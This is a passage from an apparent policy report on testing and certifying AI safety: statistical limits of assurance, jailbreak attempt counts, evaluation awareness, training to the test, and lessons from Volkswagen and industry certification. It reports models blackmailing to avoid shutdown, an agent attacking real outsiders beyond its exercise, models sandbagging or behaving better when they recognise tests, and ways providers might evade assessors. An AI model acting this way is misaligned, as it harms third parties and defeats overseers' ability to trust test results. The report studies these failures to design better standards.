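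Other writers later claimed that Littlewood and Strigini had proposed a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had never proposed one and that the same limit for every system would be "absurd". The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody can pay for.

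*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, does the same calculation for cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars match human drivers on injuries.

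Test driving alone therefore can't prove, before release, that a car is no more deadly than a human driver. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one participant asked why the fleet should be limited to 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years, and by the same reasoning the 275 million would take about five months. But a fleet of that size would normally belong to customers, so the proof would arrive after release. In the same discussion, Strigini (2025) noted that the calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. An AI developer that updates its model every few weeks would have to restart the testing after each update.

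### Users who try a thousand times

The 3/*n* limit applies to requests drawn at random, but an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each independent attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a dangerous answer. The chance of failing 1,000 times in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 3,000 attempts, the chance of success rises to about 95 per cent.

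In Gray Swan's contest in November 2026, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against even the most resistant model. At that rate, someone making about 230 independent attempts would have a 50 per cent chance of at least one success. A real attacker could do better by learning from each refusal, or by copying a prompt that already worked for someone else.

A requirement about misuse should therefore count whole attacks rather than prompts. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last reply, has run one trial. How much a failed attack tells us about a model's safety depends on how often the same method works on other models, both safe and unsafe. Kaur gives the example of a method that breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine.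 If the method breaks 85 per cent of safe models too, the odds fall by only a third.

To estimate the first of these percentages, the tester has to try the method on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result. A standard could require them to publish it.

### When a model fails to show a capability

Tests for dangerous capabilities are lopsided in a different way, because success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can, unless it found the answer somewhere. Failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester gave it too little time, the wrong tools or a poor prompt, or that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

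In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much the time allowance matters. They tested up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They set much higher token limits than usual and let the models submit several answers on most benchmarks.

| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain |
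|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems, so the averages are rough. The hacking results are more worrying for a regulator, because all ten models tested on a set of 71 challenges were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. A tester who had set a lower cap would have recorded failures on tasks the models could do. Newer models also tended to reach higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget could underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

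Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't. Hackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether an attack worked. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a similar, earlier METR result, in which the testing method affected scores on some agent tasks much more than the model version did.

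No test can confirm that a model meets the requirement "the model shall not be able to produce a working cyberattack". A drafter could instead require that the model still fail to produce one after a stated effort, with a specified number of attempts and tokens, named tools, and retraining to remove refusals. One developer already promises in its framework to match this effort to the resources of the attackers it is worried about. Stelling and colleagues scored that promise at 75 per cent and wanted the developer to explain what resources it assumed those attackers had.

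A standard could also refuse to accept a failure as conclusive while scores are still rising with the number of tokens used. McFadyen and colleagues count growth as weak when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to the score. An assessor could check this with queries and a token count, without knowing how the model was trained. Even then, scores might have leveled off only because the tester chose the wrong tools.

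### Cheaper ways to find rare failures

Developers can reply that running 3 million trials is no longer unrealistic, but the cost depends on how long each trial is. At $10 per million tokens, 3 million short exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would cost $30,000. A long task for a coding agent might use 10 million tokens, and 3 million of those would cost $300 million.

People can't read 3 million answers, so another model has to mark most of them. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubts were now about the test equipment and how the results were marked. If the marker doesn't recognise some kind of dangerous answer, ten times as many trials will produce the same clean result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes a related argument, that an assessor needs other evidence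 to rule out such explanations for a clean record before a longer one can justify more confidence.

#### Aiming at the likely failures

A tester can also sample more heavily where failures are likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which the tester takes answers from a second model that produces harmful text more often, then corrects for the difference in probability. Suppose a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance of coming from the tested model and a one-in-100 chance of coming from the second. In 1,000 samples from the second model, the tester would see it about ten times. Each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, because the tested model is 10,000 times less likely to produce that answer. Ten appearances in 1,000 samples therefore give an estimate of one in a million, without millions of trials.

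The tester needs both models' word probabilities, which developers don't always give to outsiders. The estimate will also be too low if the real model produces some kind of harm that the second model rarely does. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many partial answers from the real model and periodically shift effort towards those that seem more likely to end in failure. These methods are new, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage.

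#### Forecasting from near failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't happened yet. For each test prompt, they measure the chance that the model would give a harmful answer, even if that chance is tiny. They then look at how the highest of these chances grows with the number of prompts.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved. In the pattern Jones and colleagues found, it would halve again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the riskiest of 10,000 would have a 10⁻² chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 10⁻¹ chance, or one in ten. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem from 1,000 prompts even if none of them had produced a harmful answer.

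This method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Up to 1,000 prompts were used to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. They are useful as a warning but too imprecise for a pass mark. They also assume that future users will send the same kinds of prompts and won't adapt to the model's replies, which fits attackers poorly.

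#### Splitting the claim

A developer can test two layers of protection separately. The coding agent in the earlier safety case was supposed to cause damage in no more than 1 in 100,000 tasks, and showing this directly would take about 300,000 tasks without damage. Showing that the agent attempts something destructive in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 tasks without an attempt, and showing that the monitor catches 99 per cent of attempts takes about 300 planted attempts.

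The saving depends on multiplying the two rates, which assumes that the agent and its monitor fail independently. Engineers made a similar assumption about aircraft software when they hoped to reach extreme reliability by having separate teams write several versions of a program. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could justify that assumption at such low failure rates. A coding agent and its monitor could easily share a weakness too, especially if the same company trained both on similar data.

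#### Releasing in stages

Monitoring provides far more trials than any test before release, and a developer can reduce the harm by starting with a small share of requests. If it gave a new model 1 per cent of 10 million daily requests, it would collect 3 million in a month. A month without a failure would then support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in a million for that kind of use. If monitoring caught only half of all failures, the limit would be one in 500,000. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could also track the riskiest prompts during this period, which might give it time to act before the first serious failure. However, attackers may wait for the full release, and a single failure could be unacceptable if it helps somebody make a biological weapon.

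### Pass marks that a test can support

Pass marks for common failures are fairly reliable. A model that just meets China's 90 per cent threshold on 1,000 independent questions probably has a true failure rate of no more than about 12 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 10 per cent, the standard would have to allow at most 84 bad answers instead of 100. AILuminate's 0.1 per cent limit for its top grade is also realistic to test, since even six violations in 12,000 independent prompts could support a true rate below that limit.

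A test needs more runs when its result is close to the limit. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. At that rate, it would take about 1,300 independent runs to show that the true rate was below 5 per cent. Five repeats of the same scenario don't count as five independent runs.

A standard would also have to specify what testers report. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a score of 0 per cent, without the number of trials or the rounding rule, doesn't establish that there were no failures, since four failures in 1,000 would round to 0 per cent. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via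 Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions, of which the narrowest counts only harmful answers and the broadest also counts gibberish.

For short exchanges, a tester can establish a limit of one in a million on the failure rate if the marking is reliable and there are enough varied, realistic prompts. For long agent tasks, one in 1,000 or perhaps one in 10,000 is more realistic at present prices.

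Tests can't show whether a system meets a limit on the rarest catastrophes, because they would need too many trials. If a chatbot received 10 million requests a day and the public would accept one catastrophe in a century, the tester would need about 1.1 trillion trials without a catastrophe. A standard can still set numerical limits on more frequent failures that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an agent evading its monitor, and require the developer to investigate each failure.

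## Whether behaviour in a test carries over to use

Even three million clean trials only show how a model behaves in a test. A pass mark is useful if the model behaves much the same way for its users. It may not if the developer trained it on situations very like the test, if it recognises the test and behaves better than usual, or if customers are using a different version.

### Training to the test

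In 2025 Anthropic found that leading models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to train this out of its own models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas and counted how often it blackmailed somebody, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime.

The researchers first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples of good behaviour in them. This barely helped until the examples also explained why the behaviour was good. They then trained it on ordinary chats in which a user has the dilemma and Claude gives advice.

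| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

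The last two models look equally safe in this table, but Anthropic also tested them with a separate automated audit that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic's products showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, where it hardly ever blackmailed anyone. In unfamiliar situations, though, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

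An outsider who had only the blackmail test would have scored Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 nearly the same. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

A brief description of the training wouldn't have helped the outsider much either. In the advice chats, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent, although "we trained the model on ethical advice" would describe both versions. Earlier training matters too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical training in good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

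Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own small and medium-sized models, and the separate audit also has gaps. Kutasov and colleagues think training on test-like cases makes sense for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting round a model's safeguards. A standard that banned such training altogether would stop developers from fixing the faults that assessors found.

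### Hidden questions and new ones

Even if an assessor keeps the test questions secret, as MLCommons does, a developer can guess what they are like. Anthropic's training dilemmas were only similar in structure to the test, but training on them still lowered the score.

An assessor therefore needs new kinds of scenario as well as new examples of familiar kinds. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of familiar scenarios and 12 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The developer may have trained the model to do well on the familiar test, or the new scenarios may simply be harder. Running both sets on an older model that predates the familiar test's publication would help to distinguish these explanations. If the older model misbehaves at about the same rate on both, difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap.

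Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did something like this for mathematics in 2024, writing about 1,200 new school problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models' scores hardly dropped. A safety assessor has a harder job, because nobody has a good way to match two ethical dilemmas for difficulty.

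### Good answers and bad actions

Kutasov and colleagues trace much of the blackmail problem to a difference between training and use. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, but the test gave the model tools and let it act. A standard can make a similar mistake by certifying a model for work as an agent after testing only what it says.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into an extreme case in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a simulated network. The model had real internet access and lacked the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software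 project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted that run from the middle in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 clues that the stranger was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. The more clues they added, the more often the model said, when they asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But with all 16 clues, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

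Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it work. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to check this.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was already common in 2025. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Evaluation awareness has since become a serious problem for anyone trying to tell whether models are improving.

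After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each naming a permitted target, and ran eight models through them. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
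| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5's result shows why it is risky to rely on broad safety scores. In the model's system card, which reports on tests and safeguards, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of other developers' models. But in these exercises it attacked over seven times as often as Opus 4.8 and more than eight times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is slightly unfair, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often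 in longer runs.

GPT-5.5's result of zero is also only partly reassuring. The model mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack where an attack is easier.

The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 had much lower attack rates, but they also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the lower rates. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training.

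A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *a* of its test runs. If it misbehaves at rate *r* in the other runs, the tester will measure

*m* = *r* × (1 − *a*)

so the rate without recognition is *r* = *m*/(1 − *a*). For a model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs and recognises half of them, *r* is 2 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, *r* is 10 per cent. A measured rate of zero gives zero whatever the value of *a*, but it then rests only on the runs the model didn't recognise, which may be very few.

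Nobody knows *a*. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 says that the model's awareness of being tested is significant and that the model doesn't always express it. In Järviniemi and colleagues' study, Mythos 5 suggested unprompted that the exercise was a test of behaviour in 2 per cent of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers said that it was at least partly such a test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true figure could be anywhere between 2 and 45 per cent.

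#### What OpenAI's models showed

OpenAI tested whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. But GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 32 per cent of the UK exercises, so its result on OpenAI's test did not carry over even to another test of much the same fault.

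Astra's 32 per cent is also hard to interpret, for the opposite reason. In 89 per cent of the UK runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nobody in the test is real may take actions it would avoid in real use, which would make the test too pessimistic. In the same run, it could also think that somebody is grading its conduct, which will tend to make the test too optimistic.

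OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now states in a change log that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarifies which tests OpenAI wrote after training the model, which is useful to anyone worried about training to the test. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples when Astra reasoned at high effort.

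The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra and scored similarly on most behavioural tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, but the scores alone can't show it.

#### When a good score is a worry

After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote in June that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Finding out would require deep access to the developer's systems.

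Good and bad test results deserve different weight. If a bad score showed that a model was dangerous and a good one showed that it was hiding something, the developer could fairly complain that the test was pointless. An attack in a test is good evidence of a fault, even if the model says that it is in a simulation, because models also say this when the situation is real. Mythos 5 said it about real people, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI's models mention being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic, where the work is real. Good behaviour is some evidence of safety, but it becomes weaker as the model gets better at recognising tests.

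More realistic tests can provide somewhat better evidence of how a model will behave in use. OpenAI has tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating its employees' real coding sessions. An assessor with access to the model's internals can also try to suppress the activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model behaves worse.

### Whether customers get the tested model

A test result is also specific to the version and settings tested. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people choose between two anonymous answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and labelled it experimental. The downloadable version came 32nd.

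A model can also change while keeping the same name. In March 2023 and again in June, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Even without further training, the company can change the system prompt, the filters, the tools or the amount of reasoning, or round the weights more coarsely to save money.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin showed in 2024 that an outsider can detect many such changes from answers alone. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects about ten answers to each, and measures how similar every pair of answers is. If both are the same model, an answer from the service should resemble an answer from the trusted copy as closely as two answers from the same source resemble each other. The test statistic is

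similarity within the service + similarity within the copy − 2 × similarity between them

If the average similarity is 0.30 within each source and 0.22 between them, the result is 0.16. For identical models, it should be close to zero. To see whether 0.16 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and recalculate the result each time.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical change about 77 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. A failed comparison is a reason to repeat the safety tests, but it doesn't show that the model is unsafe, because a change such as coarser rounding might leave it just as safe.

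Meta publishes its models' weights, so anyone can make a trusted copy. For a secret model, the assessor would have to record enough answers during the official test to compare with later ones. The comparison also works less well against a company that is trying to deceive the assessor. In 2025 Will Cai and colleagues found that tests using only text were poor at detecting subtle changes, and at detecting services that substituted another model for only some requests. Tests using word probabilities worked better, where the service provided them. A company could also recognise the assessor's prompts and send only those to the approved model.

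### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Volkswagen did much the same with cars. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust from three diesel cars on American roads. The Council hoped to show Europeans that diesels could run cleanly under stricter American limits, and nobody was looking for fraud.

The engineers put portable analysers in the cars and drove them through cities, over hills and along motorways. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met it on the road too, so the limit was achievable.

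When California's regulators began asking questions, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. The regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. In September 2015, with approval of its next models at stake, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test and turned up the emissions controls during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

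The West Virginia engineers exposed the problem without seeing the code, by taking the same measurement in ordinary use. This is encouraging for anyone who has to assess a secret AI model.

European officials had been working on a road test since 2011, because diesels from many manufacturers polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. From September 2017 new models had to pass one. A car carries a portable analyser for 90 to 120 minutes in town, in the country and on the motorway. At first it could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. In 2020 this fell to 1.43 times the limit for new models. Manufacturers must also tell the authorities, in confidence, about software that changes the emissions controls under particular conditions. Since September 2020 national authorities have had to test cars already on the market,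 and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote its cheating software on purpose, investigators could find it, and courts could punish the company and some of its managers. An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. If training rewards good behaviour only in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those situations. The developer may be as unaware of this as the regulator, and there is no line of code to find. Heavier penalties for fraud would have deterred Volkswagen, but they can't deter a developer from something it doesn't know about.

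### What a standard could require

A standard could require the developer to state whether it had trained the model on each test or on similar scenarios. The assessor would add kinds of scenario that the developer hadn't seen and report the scores on those separately. The assessor could compare the two sets of scores without access to training records, but would need those records to confirm the developer's statement.

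The standard could also correct the score for awareness by dividing the misbehaviour rate by the share of runs the model did not recognise as tests. With a limit of 1 per cent, a model that misbehaves in 0.3 per cent of runs would pass if it recognised 60 per cent of them as tests, because its corrected rate would be 0.75 per cent (0.3/0.4). It would fail if it recognised 80 per cent, because the rate would be 1.5 per cent (0.3/0.2). A model that recognised nearly every run would get no verdict, even if it misbehaved in none of them. The correction would give developers a reason to train models not to mention tests, so the standard would also need the rule against rewarding or penalising written reasoning.

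The closest equivalent of the European road test is a random sample of customers' sessions. An assessor's software could run inside the developer's systems, count instances of the same misbehaviour in the test and in those sessions, and report only the totals. Customers would have to agree to this. The software would make mistakes, but the comparison can still be useful if they are equally common in both places.

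To help check that the system in use is the one tested, the certificate would name the exact model version, system prompt, tools, filters and reasoning settings. The assessor would buy access through an ordinary account at unannounced times and compare the answers with those it recorded during the test. A small change might require only a short repeat test, while new weights might require repeating the full test.

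A standard can set a consequence for a model that does worse in use than in the test, without requiring the assessor to prove that anyone meant to cheat. A drafter could write, "If the rate in use exceeds the rate in the test by more than the stated margin, the test result shall not count towards conformity until the developer has explained and corrected the difference."

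## How outcome-based and process-based rules have worked in other industries

Even if tests and audits work as intended, a standard is worth having only if it makes people safer than they would be without it. Other industries have had both outcome-based and process-based rules for decades, and researchers have studied the results. They know more about process-based rules, probably because certificates make it easy to tell which companies follow them.

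### Whether certification makes companies safer

Certified companies might have fewer accidents because careful companies are more likely to seek certification (which researchers call selection) or because certification makes companies more careful. Either way, customers can use certification to find a safer supplier. But a government that makes a standard compulsory benefits only if certification changes what companies do, because a certificate that every company must have no longer identifies the careful ones.

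Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found that workplaces seeking OHSAS 18001 certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification reduced those numbers further. OHSAS 18001 is a workplace safety standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001, requires procedures rather than results. The researchers combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries. To estimate the effect of certification, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how much each group improved. For example, if the certified workplaces went from 10 injuries a year to 7 while the others went from 10 to 9, the estimated effect would be two fewer injuries a year, since the third would probably have been avoided anyway.

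Other researchers have made similar comparisons for quality and pollution. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied certification to ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied certification to ISO 14001, its environmental counterpart. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied laws instead. In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it.

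| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues, workplace safety | Certified US workplaces and similar uncertified ones | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Levine and Toffel, quality | Adopters and similar non-adopters among nearly 1,000 Californian companies | Adopters were far less likely to close; their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not |
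| Potoski and Prakash, environment | 151 certified US facilities and 3,558 uncertified ones | About 25 fewer days a year out of compliance with clean air rules |
| Bennear, planning laws | Just over 31,000 US factories, some in the 14 states and some elsewhere | Larger falls in toxic releases in the 14 states |

These results are mostly encouraging, but none of the researchers could assign companies to a standard at random. A company that has just hired a good safety manager might get certified and have fewer injuries, and the manager could be the reason for both. Matching doesn't help if the data don't show which companies hired such a manager. Similarly, a Californian company that expects to grow may adopt ISO 9001 to win bigger customers and would have survived without it.

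The ISO 14001 estimate is the least reliable. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year. Potoski and Prakash arrived at 25 fewer days a year by estimating how the certified facilities would have behaved without a certificate. Their model implies that these facilities would have done worse than the uncertified ones. This is plausible, because facilities with perfect records were among the least likely to seek a certificate, but most of the estimated benefit comes from a statistical correction.

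The correction relies partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its legal compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek certification. The researchers defend this by pointing out that American clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping rather than limits on emissions. They got much the same result without this assumption, but the correction then depends on an assumption about how unmeasured differences between facilities are distributed. In *Covenants with weak swords*, the same researchers found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

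Bennear's study largely avoids self-selection by companies, because a planning law applies to factories whether or not their managers care about pollution. But the states chose to pass these laws, and a state with a strong environmental movement may pressure factories in other ways too. The factories also reported their own releases.

### Why a plan that nobody has to follow might work

Massachusetts's planning law required a company to study how toxic chemicals moved through its factory, write a plan to use less of them and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). The company didn't have to follow the plan or meet any target.

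Even so, factories under such laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable factories, according to an early version of Bennear's estimate reported in Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. Coglianese and Nash suggest that companies miss improvements that would pay for themselves, because finding them takes time. A factory might save money by reusing a solvent, but no manager gives an engineer a month to find out. If the law requires the search, the company has a good reason to act on what it finds.

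If this explanation is right, planning rules should work best where the safer choice is also cheaper. Coglianese and Nash report that participants at a Harvard conference doubted that such rules alone would make companies invest large sums or change their business. An AI developer that found its most profitable model unsafe to release would have a strong reason to ignore its own plan.

The threat of outright bans on toxic chemicals may also have helped. Massachusetts companies had agreed to the planning law to avoid such bans, so they had an interest in making the law look effective.

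### Certificates without the conduct

Even when certification has an average benefit, some companies can get a certificate and carry on as before. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, studied how well facilities implemented ISO 14001. Overall, certified facilities did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Those that implemented the standard well did better, and those that implemented it badly did not, although both groups held the same certificate. Some of the good implementers may have been well-run facilities that would have polluted less anyway.

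Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified companies in China chose how closely to follow the standards based partly on whether customers monitored them and might punish them. A bank that buys access to an AI model could monitor the developer by asking for its latest incident records, and would learn more from them than from a copy of the certificate.

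Government enforcement seems to matter too. Coglianese and Nash describe a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency set goals for cleaning up the Charles River in Boston. The water became much cleaner, but the researchers who studied the programme thought inspections and enforcement had played a major role. About 300 metal-finishing companies joined another of the agency's programmes and could show that they had reduced their environmental impact since 1992. Many of those reductions came before the programme started in 1998, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated its effect.

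The evidence is less clear on whether certificates can make up for weak laws. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that ISO 14001 would work if the compulsory rules were weaker. But *From Quality Control to Labor Protection*, which covers 92 countries from 1993 to 2012, found that an increase in ISO 9001 certificates was associated with fewer workplace injuries, especially where laws on workers' rights were weak. The association was small, with 1 per cent more certificates corresponding to a 0.04 per cent lower injury rate. The figures are national, so we can't tell whether the certified companies were the ones that became safer.

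### When an outcome rule works

Coglianese recommended outcome rules in *Management-Based Regulation* for cases where results can be measured, but he examined them more critically in a 2017 article, "The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation". He argued that their popularity rests largely on theory, because few researchers have tested how well they work. A regulator can enforce only what it measures, so a company has a reason to satisfy the measurement even when doing so doesn't improve safety. Volkswagen did this deliberately in emissions tests, but a company can also do it without cheating, by designing for the test and giving little thought to anything else. Small companies may not want the freedom to choose a method, because working out how to comply costs them more than following instructions.

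American rules on child-resistant packaging had mixed results. A manufacturer can use any cap it likes, but at least 80 per cent of a panel of small children must fail to open the package within ten minutes, even after a demonstration. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 1996 that such packaging had cut young children's deaths from swallowing prescription drugs by 45 per cent. He had no comparison group without the caps, so his estimate depends on how well he projected the deaths that would have occurred without them. W. Kip Viscusi, another economist, had found no clear benefit for aspirin in 1984. He suggested that some parents left the caps off or became less careful about where they kept the bottle.

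The original test also checked whether adults could open the package, but it used adults no older than 45. Many older people struggled with the caps, and a cap left off doesn't protect children. In 1995 the Commission changed the test to use adults aged 50 to 70. The outcome rule had led to caps that didn't suit some users, but regulators could see the problem and knew which part of the test to change.

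### New Zealand's leaky buildings

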